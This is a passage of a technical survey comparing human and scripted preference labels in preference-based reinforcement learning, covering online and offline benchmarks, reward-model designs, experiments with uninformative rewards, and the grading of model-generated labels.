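Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks with 700 human labels, and compared them with agents trained with 350, 700 or 1,400 scripted labels. Depending on the task, the 700 human labels did about as well as 350 to 700 scripted ones.

Human labels did clearly better than scripted labels on one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant. The contractors' instructions put standing upright first and speed second, which was a useful guide for a robot learning to move. The task reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

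On seven Atari games, with 5,500 human labels each, people did about as well as the program or slightly worse. Their labels were often worth about as much as 3,300 scripted ones. Two games stood out:

- **Qbert**, in which a character hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks. The human-taught agent never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of this game are confusing to judge.
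- **Enduro**, a racing game. The human-taught agent beat one that the researchers had trained on the game's real score with a standard algorithm. An agent that explores at random seldom overtakes a car, so the score gives it little to learn from. The contractors rewarded any progress toward overtaking.

The walker's reward is dense, so in the first round the oracle teacher labels one of two equally hopeless clips as better where people see a tie. Enduro's reward is sparse, so the teacher rates two clips as equal even when people can see that the car in one of them is catching up. People had the advantage in both cases because they judged the clips by how close the agent was to doing something useful. This suggests that the density of the task reward partly determines when a scripted teacher is a poor substitute for people.

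The researchers' choices affected how much human and scripted labels could differ. They removed the penalty for large joint torques from the robot tasks because a person watching a clip can't see torque, which brought the scripted teacher's standard closer to a human's. Some of their instructions had the opposite effect. In Reacher, an arm has to stay close to a target, and the researchers told contractors to prefer a clip in which the arm stays at an intermediate distance over one in which it is near for a while and then far away. If the reward falls in proportion to distance, the two clips can earn equal totals, and the oracle teacher would be indifferent between them. No sum of such per-step rewards can reproduce the rule the contractors were given.

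The human results on the games are single runs, like those on the robots, so chance may explain some of the differences between tasks. Christiano and colleagues offer three reasons why human labels lagged on the games: labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors working on the same run, and uneven labelling rates that concentrated labels on a narrow part of the agent's behaviour. The Apple study used fixed rounds and the majority vote of 50 people, which should have reduced all three problems, but human labels still lagged at the end.

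### How researchers use people now

Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 45 preference-learning papers from 2012 to 2024, excluding work on language models and papers available only as preprints. People other than the authors gave feedback in 22 of them, and only nine of those included non-experts. The median number of participants, where known, is 19. The count of 22 may be slightly low, because the survey lists RIME as having no human test, although five students labelled its backflip clips.

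Muslimani and Taylor's evaluation of their method, SDP, is a good example of current practice, with many scripted experiments and one small human study. Before any teacher gets involved, SDP collects 50,000 steps of an agent moving at random, labels every step with the lowest possible reward, and trains the reward model on them. The agent also trains on this data and then acts for a while, so that the teacher's first clips show something other than random movement.

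The researchers tested SDP with a scripted teacher by adding it to four preference-based algorithms on nine tasks, running each combination five times. SDP significantly improved either the final score or the area under the learning curve in 23 of the 36 comparisons, and made neither significantly worse in any comparison.

The human study had 16 participants. Seven taught a pendulum to swing up and balance, using 40 labels, and twelve did the same for a pole on a moving cart, using 48 (three people did both). Each participant labelled for both SDP and plain PEBBLE, and a session took 1 to 1.5 hours. In each task, SDP significantly outperformed PEBBLE on at least one of the two measures. On the cart task, SDP did about equally well with human and scripted teachers, which Muslimani and Taylor take to suggest that their scripted results can generalise to people.

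This evidence is modest. The human study used these two tasks because a few dozen labels were enough to solve them, and nobody tested SDP with people on the walking, running or robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE was the only one of the four algorithms in the study. The instructions also told participants to prefer the clip in which the pole swung higher, a standard that is easy to see and probably close to the task reward. SDP's main gain comes from a stage without any teacher, so one would expect it to survive a change of labeller. A method whose advantage depended on how it interprets labels would be a harder test.

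The design of a human study can also make people label more like the scripted teacher. In the human test of *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers gave 400 labels on a task in which a robot arm opens a window. The interface displayed each clip's total reward above it as a "soft reference", so a volunteer who was unsure could read off the oracle teacher's answer. The researchers also asked the volunteers to avoid ties, the answer that most distinguished the Apple crowd from the oracle. The new method learned faster than PEBBLE in this test, but the labels partly reflected the oracle's answers.

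Fewer studies have examined how people choose than how well their agents score. In *Decomposition and Foresight*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a prototype in which an agent learns its reward from real users, and compared human and simulated teachers in a between-subjects study with 18 users. They examined patterns in the teachers' choices and the behaviour of the resulting agents. With so few people divided between conditions, the study is better suited to finding habits of judgement than to measuring small differences in return.

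Some recent evidence is more favourable to scripted feedback. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) found only a small gap between agents trained on human ratings and agents trained on simulated ones. However, their eight participants rated clips from a fixed dataset, so they never had to judge an agent that was changing in response to their answers.

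## Human and scripted labels on fixed datasets

In offline reinforcement learning, the recorded behaviour is the same whoever supplies the labels, so a person and a program can judge exactly the same pairs of clips. The agents trained on their labels can't produce different behaviour that then needs different labels. In the Apple study, this was true only of the first labelling round.

Researchers draw pairs of segments from a fixed dataset, often at random, and a teacher labels each pair. They then fit a reward model to the labels, use it to assign a reward to every step in the dataset, and train an agent on the result with an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. The teacher labels no new segments after that, so its feedback cannot correct an agent that exploits a mistake in the reward model.

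Most of the recordings come from D4RL, a public collection for offline learning. Its locomotion sets show simulated robots such as a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. A "medium" set comes from a partly trained policy, a "medium-replay" set holds all the data stored while training such a policy, and a "medium-expert" set adds expert runs to medium ones. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot earns a reward only when it reaches a goal in a maze. The Adroit sets show a robot hand turning a pen, opening a door or hammering a nail. D4RL scores are based on the task reward, with 0 for a random policy and 100 for an expert.

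### A reward model for uneven attention

Preference Transformer, which Kim and colleagues built for people who do not add up a clip evenly, keeps the logistic form of Bradley–Terry but changes the score of a segment:

$$S(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\hat r_t,\qquad P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0]=\frac{\exp S(\sigma^1)}{\exp S(\sigma^0)+\exp S(\sigma^1)}.$$

A transformer reads the clip in order and produces each reward $\hat r_t$ from the clip up to step $t$. A final attention layer then compares all the steps with each other and produces each weight $w_t$ from the whole clip. The weights add up to 1, so a clip's score is a weighted average of its rewards.

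Suppose one hopper clip earns 0.9 per step for 97 steps and nothing for the three steps in which the hopper stumbles, while another earns 0.8 on each of 100 steps. The totals are 87.3 and 80, so the oracle teacher prefers the clip with the stumble. If the model gives each stumbling step a weight of 0.1 and divides the remaining 0.7 among the other steps, that clip scores 0.63. The steady clip scores 0.8 under any weights that sum to 1, so the model can predict that a person prefers it.

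However, Kim and colleagues train the agent on $\hat r_t$ alone, without the weights, so an agent that adds up the rewards in this example would still choose the stumbling run. The weights help the agent only if they lead the model to learn better rewards.

### The transformer's lead under two teachers

Kim and colleagues labelled the pairs themselves because they expected crowd labels to be noisy and thought control tasks need experts. They collected 100 to 1,000 labels per dataset, comparing three-second clips of 100 steps. Their written rules put the manner of movement ahead of distance. A clip loses if the ant has fallen or is heading the wrong way, even if it is closer to the goal, or if the walker is about to fall, even if it has travelled further. Distance decides only when the two clips are otherwise nearly equal.

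They fitted three reward models to these labels and to labels from an oracle teacher: the standard model, which sums per-step rewards; a recurrent network (LSTM), whose reward depends on earlier steps; and Preference Transformer. They then trained policies on each model's rewards with the same offline algorithm, implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids estimating the value of actions missing from the dataset. The table gives averages over eight runs per dataset, with four datasets per domain. The robot-arm scores are success rates.

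| Domain | Task reward | Labels | Summed reward | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 58.79 | scripted | 26.31 | 38.97 | 50.00 |
| | | human | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 |
| Locomotion | 84.37 | scripted | 79.60 | 85.56 | 80.10 |
| | | human | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 |
| Robot arm | 78.56 | scripted | 77.31 | 73.37 | 77.63 |
| | | human | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.68 |

The choice of teacher changes the results most on locomotion. With scripted labels, the LSTM scores highest and the transformer beats the summed model by half a point. With human labels, the transformer scores highest and beats the summed model by 21 points. The scripted results alone would have given researchers little reason to adopt the transformer for these tasks.

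Part of this reversal may be chance. On the hopper's medium-expert set, the transformer scored 39 with scripted labels and 69 with human ones, with standard deviations of about 30 in both cases. Without that dataset, the transformer leads the summed model by 14 points with scripted labels and 25 with human ones, so the more dependable finding is that human labels enlarge its lead. Most of that increase comes from the hopper's medium-replay set, where the summed model scored 63 with scripted labels and 12 with human ones, while the transformer scored 94 and 85.

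On AntMaze, by contrast, the transformer beats the summed model by more than 20 points with either human or scripted labels. The scripted labels follow a summed per-step reward, as the summed model assumes, yet that model scored only 26 with them. A better account of human judgement cannot explain the transformer's lead, because the lead also appears with scripted labels. Kim and colleagues suggest that the transformer uses the history of a clip to produce a reward that is easier for the agent to learn from.

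They also plot how often the two teachers agreed, and describe disagreement as quite high on every task. In one AntMaze pair, the scripted teacher prefers the ant that is closer to the goal, even though it has flipped over, while the human prefers the other. This is slightly odd because they describe the AntMaze reward as sparse, and a sparse reward would be zero for most clips wherever the ant stood. Their AntMaze teacher may have used a denser reward than the one they describe.

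The walker example is easier to interpret. A walker that is toppling forward can still earn reward for speed until the clip ends, and the clip's total reward doesn't include the reward lost after the fall. A person can see that the walker is about to fall, but the written rules also told the labellers to mark such clips down, so the disagreement between human and scripted labels partly reflects the difference between those rules and the task reward.

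### When the offline algorithm reacts to the teacher

An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, repeated the comparison with a method that has no reward model. Their method, DPPO, works in two stages. It first trains a network to predict which of two segments the teacher would prefer, with a penalty that keeps the prediction near 50% for two segments that largely overlap. It then uses this network to label pairs from the whole recording and trains the policy to act more like the winners than the losers. The distance $d(\pi,\sigma)$ is the average gap between the actions that policy $\pi$ would take and those recorded in the segment. For a winner $\sigma^0$ and a loser $\sigma^1$, training raises

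$$\log\frac{\exp(-d(\pi,\sigma^0))}{\exp(-d(\pi,\sigma^0))+\exp(-\lambda\, d(\pi,\sigma^1))},$$

where $\lambda$ is less than 1, so that the policy pays a price for moving away from both segments.

An and colleagues compared DPPO with Preference Transformer paired with each of two offline algorithms, IQL and conservative Q-learning (CQL). CQL lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the data. They reused the human labels of Kim and colleagues for the hopper, the walker and the pen, and labelled the cheetah and a simulated kitchen themselves. These are the averages with human labels over five runs per dataset.

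| Domain | Preference Transformer + CQL | Preference Transformer + IQL | DPPO | IQL with task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 62.2 | 67.8 | 78.8 | 82.7 |
| Pen | 25.0 | 48.0 | 75.7 | 52.6 |
| Kitchen | 13.2 | 44.1 | 51.0 | 54.7 |

The scripted-teacher results appear only as a bar chart of averages. DPPO still comes first, and An and colleagues report that DPPO and Preference Transformer with IQL have scores similar to those with human labels. Preference Transformer with CQL drops significantly. It was already last with human labels, so the order does not change, but it falls further behind the other two.

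The two Preference Transformer baselines use the same kind of reward model, so the drop comes from how CQL responds to a reward learned from scripted labels. An and colleagues see the drop as evidence that human and scripted preferences are not interchangeable. But Yuan and colleagues found that CQL sometimes collapses on learned rewards, so instability may account for some of the drop.

Results also vary between laboratories that use the same human labels. On the hopper's medium-replay set, Kim and colleagues reported 84.5 ± 4.1 for their method with IQL, and An and colleagues got 59.7 ± 25.8. This 25-point difference is larger than most differences between human and scripted labels in either paper.

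An and colleagues left AntMaze out of their tests because of a bug. The recordings are based on a goal that changes at random between episodes, but the environment used for scoring has a single fixed goal. When they corrected the environment, the scores of IQL trained on the task reward fell from 55–66 across the four datasets to 1.5–14.5. The transformer's largest lead over the summed model with human labels is on AntMaze, where the environment doesn't match the data. The bug affects every method and both teachers alike, so it does limited harm to the comparison between teachers, but the scores are weak evidence of how well any method solves the intended task.

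### A crowd that follows the experimenters' rules

For Uni-RLHF, Yuan and colleagues had crowd workers label 2,000 pairs of 200-step clips for each locomotion dataset. They gave the workers rules and examples, checked labels during collection, rewrote the task descriptions where they saw common problems, and filtered out labels that disagreed too often with the experts'.

The researchers piloted this procedure on left-c, a simulated left turn at a crossroads. Experts labelled 300 trajectory segments, and the researchers then measured the crowd's accuracy with the task description alone, with the examples added, and with the filter added as well. Accuracy rose at each stage, reaching the 98% agreement described earlier.

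The 98% measures agreement with the researchers' standard. For left-c, the rules apply in a strict order. A car that finishes beats one that doesn't, and a car that stays on the road beats one that crashes or leaves it. If neither rule decides, the faster car wins, so preferring a gentler, slower turn counts as an error. Workers may call a tie if the average speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres per second.

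The filter doesn't distinguish such a worker from a careless one. If workers must match the expert labels on at least 80% of 20 test pairs, someone who agrees with the experts on 95% of pairs in general will almost always pass. Someone who agrees on 70% will pass about 24% of the time, whether the disagreements come from inattention or from a consistent preference for something else. The remaining crowd agrees with the experimenters more than the original one did, as Yuan and colleagues intended. They write that the process aligns the crowd with the experts.

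In some tasks, the experimenters' standard is close to the program's. The instructions for the Atari games Breakout, Enduro and Qbert all include the rule that "scoring more should be considered a better choice", which an oracle teacher also follows. The locomotion rules differ more from the program's because, like those of Kim and colleagues, they put steady movement ahead of distance. Rajaram and colleagues, who reuse labels from Kim and colleagues and from An and colleagues, describe the labellers as domain experts who also judged by specific criteria.

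### Crowd labels against scripted labels

Yuan and colleagues used three offline algorithms to train agents on the task reward, on scripted labels and on crowd labels. One of the algorithms, TD3BC, penalises the policy for departing from the recorded actions. They fitted two kinds of reward model, a plain network whose per-step rewards are summed and a transformer modelled on Preference Transformer. The table gives average D4RL scores over three runs per dataset.

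| Algorithm | Domain | Task reward | Plain, scripted | Plain, crowd | Transformer, scripted | Transformer, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Locomotion | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| | AntMaze | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| | Adroit | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 | 55.4 | 54.1 |
| CQL | Locomotion | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| | AntMaze | 50.7 | 29.3 | 37.1 | 45.6 | 50.1 |
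| | Adroit | 2.1 | 42.4 | 40.2 | 41.6 | 42.2 |
| TD3BC | Locomotion | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| | AntMaze | 19.3 | 28.4 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 25.4 |
| | Adroit | 14.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

Yuan and colleagues claim that crowd labels are competitive with scripted ones in most environments, and their IQL results support this. Their plain network scored 0.4 points lower with crowd labels on locomotion, 3.0 lower on AntMaze and 4.1 lower on Adroit. The spreads they report imply standard errors of about 1.5, 2.6 and 4.9 points for these differences, so with three runs none of them is distinguishable from zero.

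The Adroit gap comes almost entirely from one dataset, in which the hand hammers a nail. Crowd labels scored 91.2 ± 62.3 there, against 127.4 ± 0.2 for scripted labels. The crowd-label result would fit two runs near 127 and one near 19, so a single failed run probably accounts for the whole difference.

The abstract goes further and calls the results competitive with well-designed manual rewards. With IQL and the plain network, agents trained on crowd labels roughly matched those trained on the task reward on AntMaze but scored 8 points lower on locomotion and 10 lower on Adroit. Scripted labels lowered locomotion scores almost as much, so nearly all of that loss comes from learning a reward from comparisons rather than from using human labels. The pattern is clearer with CQL, which lost 27 points on locomotion with scripted labels and 28 with crowd labels. CQL failed on Adroit when trained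 on the task reward, so its task-reward score is not a useful baseline there.

TD3BC is the clear exception. With the plain network, its locomotion average was 23 points lower with crowd labels than with scripted ones, a gap of about four standard errors. On the walker's medium dataset, it scored 26.3 with crowd labels and 86.0 with scripted ones.

The crowd's labels for the walker were not necessarily bad. IQL scored 78.4 on the same dataset with crowd labels and the plain network, and TD3BC scored 84.1 with crowd labels and the transformer. The failure occurred only when crowd labels, a plain network and TD3BC were combined, and Yuan and colleagues do not explain it. The task-reward scores they print for TD3BC on the three walker datasets are identical to IQL's, including the spreads, which suggests a copying error. The gap between TD3BC's scores with labels and with the task reward is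 therefore also uncertain.

### Where the crowd did better

On five Atari games, with 2,000 labelled pairs each, Yuan and colleagues report that crowd labels consistently beat scripted ones. The averages are higher on all five, but on Boxing, Enduro and Pong the difference is well within the spread of three runs. The Qbert result is suggestive, with agents scoring 11,302 ± 313 with crowd labels and 8,171 ± 2,388 with scripted ones. The large difference is on Breakout, where they scored 33.5 ± 10.8 with crowd labels and 3.0 ± 1.0 with scripted ones, though both are far below the 79.9 of an agent trained on the game's own score.

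Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details of play that a simple reward does not capture. Since the crowd was told to prefer the higher score, human labels probably gain their advantage on clips where the score does not settle the comparison but a person can see, for example, that the paddle is about to miss the ball.

Two of the games contrast with the 2017 experiments. In 2017, short clips of Qbert seemed to confuse the contractors. Yuan and colleagues asked their workers to play each game for at least ten minutes before labeling, which may have helped. On Enduro, agents trained on human labels had outperformed those trained on the game's score in 2017, because an exploring agent seldom overtakes a car. Recordings from a half-trained agent already contain overtaking, and the human advantage disappeared in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. The agent trained on crowd labels scored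 191.5, against 196.9 for one trained on the game's score.

In simulated driving, crowd labels gave a higher success rate with IQL than either the scripted labels or the task reward on one of three tasks, the left turn. Yuan and colleagues wrote a reward with eight parts, including 20 points for reaching the goal, a penalty of 40 for a collision, and smaller penalties for changing lanes and taking time.

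| Driving task | Task reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Left turn (left-c) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Cars cutting in | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The crowd's advantage on the left turn is large compared with the spreads of 0.03, but the researchers also tuned their pipeline on this task. The first rule on the workers' list was to prefer a car that finishes over one that doesn't, which is close to success rate, the final measure. The scripted teacher followed the task reward, which could let lane changes and time outweigh finishing. The crowd's criterion was therefore closer to the final measure than the task reward was.

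### Which method wins

In the Uni-RLHF table, the ranking of methods also differs between scripted and crowd labels. The plain network beat the transformer in five of the nine combinations of algorithm and domain with scripted labels, but in only one with crowd labels. Two of the four reversals involve differences of about two points or less and could easily be noise. The reversal for TD3BC on locomotion is large, from an 11-point lead for the plain network with scripted labels to a 20-point lead for the transformer with crowd labels.

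Crowd labels shifted the comparison in the transformer's favour in seven of the nine combinations. This agrees with what Kim and colleagues found on locomotion with different labellers, far fewer labels and shorter clips. The most likely explanation is that human labels contain patterns that a model with weights and history can fit but a summed reward cannot, and that scripted labels lack such patterns. Most of the individual differences are too small to confirm this with three runs each, and each task has only one set of crowd labels, so the spreads do not include variation between crowds.

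The best choice of offline algorithm also depends on the label source. With the plain network on locomotion, TD3BC and IQL scored about the same under scripted labels, at 74.8 and 73.7. Under crowd labels, TD3BC's score fell by a third, and IQL led by 21 points.

### Newer work on the same labels

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 reuse these datasets, but not all of them test the teacher. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DPR*, replace the Bradley–Terry sum with a diffusion model, a network that learns to restore noisy data. They train it to recognise steps from winning clips and reject steps from losing ones, and they reward the agent for steps that the model recognises. They report that this beats both of Yuan and colleagues' reward models.

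Pang and colleagues use the crowd labels for their main comparison and copy the two older models' scores from the Uni-RLHF paper. The label source matters in practice because it can change which method scores higher. With TD3BC on locomotion, a new method that scored 65 would be 13 points above the plain network's score with crowd labels but 10 points below its score with scripted labels.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its method, VOTP, with both scripted and human labels. The human labels come from Kim and colleagues for locomotion and from four people without a robotics background for robot-arm tasks. VOTP averaged 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones, and most scores barely changed. The exception was the walker's medium-expert set, where the score fell from 108.1 ± 2.2 to 90.8 ± 7.0 over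 five runs. The paper calls the walker's drop slight, but on this set it is about five standard errors.

Testing one method can't produce a ranking, but the walker result can be compared with an older one. Preference Transformer, using the same source of human labels and the same recorded data, scored 110 with both human and scripted labels. The two methods would look nearly equal when tested with scripted labels and 19 points apart with human labels. The results come from two laboratories, so a difference in code could account for part of the gap.

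It is unclear how much useful information the human labels for the pen datasets contain. As described earlier, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* found that these labels contradict the task reward in more than half of the pairs, and it attributed its method's limited results there to label noise. But DPPO, trained on human labels for the same two recordings, scored 75.7 on average, while IQL trained on the task reward scored 52.6. DPPO's score would be surprising if the labels were mostly noise. The people may have preferred something useful that the reward leaves out. Alternatively, DPPO might have done well even with poor labels because it stays close to the recorded actions, which on these datasets include human demonstrations. An and colleagues did not test DPPO with deliberately wrong labels.

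*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which studies how to choose the most informative pairs to label, uses the oracle teacher for all its main experiments and adds a test on the Uni-RLHF crowd labels. It suggests that these labels may mix several patterns of preference, which might be hard for its algorithms to capture. If so, the workers did not all apply the same standard despite the filter, and a single reward model would have to average over people who want different things. Labels from one oracle teacher cannot cause this problem.

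## Scoring policies by the reward that made the labels

Nearly all the comparisons so far measure the task reward that a trained agent earns, whether a program or a person supplied its labels. This is a fair test for a scripted teacher, because the score measures exactly what the teacher prefers. A low score then means something went wrong in learning.

With human labels, an agent can also score low because it learned what people wanted and their preferences differ from the task reward. Suppose that people prefer a careful gait that earns 80% of the task reward. An agent that learns this gait perfectly scores 0.8, but an agent that learns a fast gait badly and keeps falling over can also score 0.8. The score alone can't distinguish the two cases.

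### Human labels, program's standard

In a footnote to *Preference Transformer*, Kim and colleagues justify measuring performance by the task reward, as Christiano and colleagues did, on the grounds that their labellers were experts in robotics and reinforcement learning. This assumes that experts want what the reward's designers wanted. But the same experts often disagreed with the oracle teacher, partly because of their own labelling rules. Expertise probably makes labels more careful without making labellers judge by the reward's standard. The justification is more convincing for the maze tasks, where the score depends on the ant reaching the goal, which the labellers also wanted.

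In the Apple study, Metcalf and colleagues scored every agent with the reward function that had generated the scripted labels, and the "walk" that the crowd taught turned out to be a run. Wang and colleagues print the code of this reward function in an appendix, which shows how a run affects the score. The reward per step is

$$r = u\cdot\frac{5m+1}{6},$$

where $u$ measures how high and upright the torso is, and $m$ measures speed. On the walking task, $m$ rises from 0 at a standstill to 1 at one metre per second and stays at 1 for any higher speed. A walker that keeps its torso high and upright therefore earns the same reward at four metres per second as at one.

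So running did not in itself lower the human-taught agent's score. An agent that always ran when asked to walk could even get the maximum score. The human-taught agent's lower score after the last labels must have another cause, such as a torso that dips or leans during the run, or a policy that still stumbles.

The standing task has the largest gap between the two teachers. Three quarters of its reward depends on torso height, which must reach 1.2 metres to earn that part in full. An agent with bent knees would lose some of that reward, though many people would say it was standing. This might explain some of the gap, but somebody would have to watch the agents to find out.

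### Good scores from uninformative rewards

A high score can also be misleading. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) studied which offline tasks need a reward at all. They replaced the recorded rewards in D4RL datasets with either zero or the dataset's average reward at every step, so the rewards no longer indicated which behaviour was better. They tested four offline algorithms but reported results only for advantage-weighted regression (AWR), averaged over three runs. The table shows some of these results as raw returns.

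| Dataset | True reward | Average reward at every step | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 | 18 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| 2D maze, small | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| 2D maze, medium | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |
| Merging traffic, random data | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 |

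The uninformative rewards did about as well as the true one on the hopper and the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, but much worse on the mazes and the traffic task. Shin and colleagues kept only the tasks where the true reward had a clear advantage, five of the 17.

AWR trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to actions that led to better returns than expected. If every reward is zero, no action is better than expected, so all the weights are equal and the algorithm copies the data. Copying good data produces a good policy, but the maze recordings show a ball travelling to randomly chosen places, so a policy that copies them does not head for any particular goal.

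Replacing the reward with its average worked better than replacing it with zero on all five hopper datasets. A likely reason is that a hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so a constant positive reward encourages the agent to stay up. Half-cheetah episodes have a fixed length, and neither replacement was consistently better on those datasets.

These results affect how to interpret a preference-learning score. Shin and colleagues also trained agents on oracle labels and scored them on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an agent trained on the true reward. On the hopper's medium dataset, agents trained with their five ways of choosing pairs scored between 89 and 94, but the average-reward agent, which needs no labels, works out at 104 on the same scale. On the medium maze, the best preference learner scored 86 and the average-reward agent scores below 0, so the labels clearly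 helped.

Even with the true reward, the AWR agents did far worse on the half-cheetah's expert data than on the medium data, so the similar scores on the expert data show only that all three agents did badly. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger test, with about 16,000 agents and five algorithms on 15 D4RL locomotion datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-world. They used three wrong rewards: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the true reward with its sign reversed.

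On many datasets, agents trained on these rewards did better than the policy that collected the data, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true reward. The reversed reward is the most striking case, because it rewards the hopper for moving backwards.

Li, Misra and colleagues explain this by the combination of pessimistic algorithms and helpfully biased datasets. Offline algorithms give a low value to anything the recordings do not cover, so the agent learns to stay within recorded behaviour for as long as it can, whatever the reward. Many datasets are biased towards good behaviour. Hopper and walker episodes, for example, stop when the robot falls, so the long recordings are mostly the good ones. For the runs with wrong rewards, they also removed the final step of each fall, so the data contain nothing from after a fall and an agent that stays within the data avoids falling.

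One example is a small grid world with a key and some lava. The recordings stop whenever the agent touches lava, while the longest ones end at the key. Training on each of the three wrong rewards produced a policy that reaches the key, but a policy that only imitated the data failed.

The effect disappears when the data do not have this bias. Half-cheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, and agents trained on them with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. On the medium-replay sets for the hopper and the walker, which mix the behaviour of many policies, agents with wrong rewards generally did worse than those with the true reward. Shin and colleagues found no such loss on the hopper's medium-replay set. Both results could hold if AWR did little more than imitate the data with either reward. Insensitivity to the reward would then depend on both the dataset and the algorithm.

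The algorithms also differed in the larger study. IQL was more robust to wrong rewards than CQL, which mostly failed on the walker. In the Uni-RLHF results, human and scripted labels gave nearly the same scores with IQL. This could be because the labels were equally good or because IQL depends little on them.

Kim and colleagues' results with human labels show the same difficulty. On the walker's medium-expert set, their three reward models and the task reward all scored within three points of each other, so this dataset gives almost no evidence about which reward model is better. On the hopper's medium-replay set, where the reward should matter more, the best and worst of the three models were 73 points apart.

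Li, Misra and colleagues recommend training every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one. They also propose a number for how much a dataset helps an agent with a wrong reward:

$$\text{bias}=\frac{J^*}{J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{reversed}})},$$

where $J^*$ is the estimated best possible return and the other terms are the returns under the three wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three agents earns 80, the bias is 5. If that agent earns nothing, the bias is 1. It is infinite when even the worst agent matches the best return, as happened on the expert sets for the hopper and the walker. A preference benchmark on such a dataset cannot show whether the labels taught the agent anything.

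The argument applies only to offline learning. An agent that explores for itself has no recorded data to stay close to, and a wrong reward will usually lead it to behave badly.

### Accurate predictions, poor policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found reward models that predicted new preferences almost perfectly, yet agents trained on them were useless. They used three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. A program labelled 52,326 pairs of trajectories using the task reward, and the researchers tested the fitted model on 1,770 pairs of unseen trajectories. They then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the task reward, with three runs each.

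| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

On all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad agent a higher total than the good one (45 versus 3 for Reacher). The failures therefore came from errors in the reward model, not from poor optimisation.

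In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. The two measures are the same while the spoon is in front of the face, so the model ranked the recorded trajectories correctly. But the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, and the agent learned to move the spoon toward the back of the head. In Reacher, fast rotation happened to correlate weakly with high reward in the data, and the agent learned to fold its arm and spin.

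The test pairs did not expose these errors because they came from the same kind of behaviour as the training pairs. The large number of labels did not help much either. It is exactly the number of pairs that 324 trajectories can form, so the labels compared every pair in a modest set of trajectories.

Two further experiments bear on B-Pref's noisy teachers and on human labels:

- **Noisy teachers.** Tien and colleagues trained reward models on labels from versions of Stoc, Skip, Mistake and Myopic, with a milder discount for Myopic. Test accuracy stayed high while the agents got much worse. Models trained on Stoc and Skip labels were at least as accurate as the model trained on oracle labels, yet their agents did far worse.
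- **Hidden information.** In the feeding task, the researchers removed the food's position from what the reward model could observe, although the labels still depended on it. The agent then succeeded 4% of the time, because it brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food. An agent with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the task reward. People also judge clips by things that a robot's sensors may not record.

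Scripted teachers are well suited to finding this kind of failure because careless labelling and differences in taste can't explain the result. With human labels, a researcher who saw a spinning arm and a low score might have blamed the labellers.

In this set-up, the teacher gave all its labels before the agent trained, so none of them covered the spinning arm. In an online benchmark, the weakness may not appear until labelling stops.

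### Grading model-based labellers

Language and vision models are now a common substitute for human labellers. Several papers measure the quality of these models' labels by comparing them with the scripted teacher's.

*RL-VLM-F* (2024) uses a vision-language model to pick which of two images is closer to the goal. The paper measures the model's accuracy against preference labels defined by the environment's reward function, and finds more correct than incorrect labels on every task. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* presents VOTP, a method that extends a handful of labels to many unlabelled pairs, and grades the generated labels in the same way. Excluding ties, their accuracy ranges from 67% on Sweep Into to 98.8% on the walker's medium-replay set.

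These accuracies measure agreement with a program, so they depend on the program's assumptions. In the first round of the Apple study, the oracle teacher matched the crowd on 75% of the walking pairs. A model that matched the oracle on 95% of those pairs could match the crowd on anything from 70% to 80% of them. A model that copied the crowd's answers exactly would score 75% on walking and 58% on running against the oracle, and it would look like a poor labeller.

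VOTP's results include a possible example. Its generated labels were 93.6% accurate on the walker's medium-expert set, but its score on that set dropped by 17 points when human labels replaced scripted ones.

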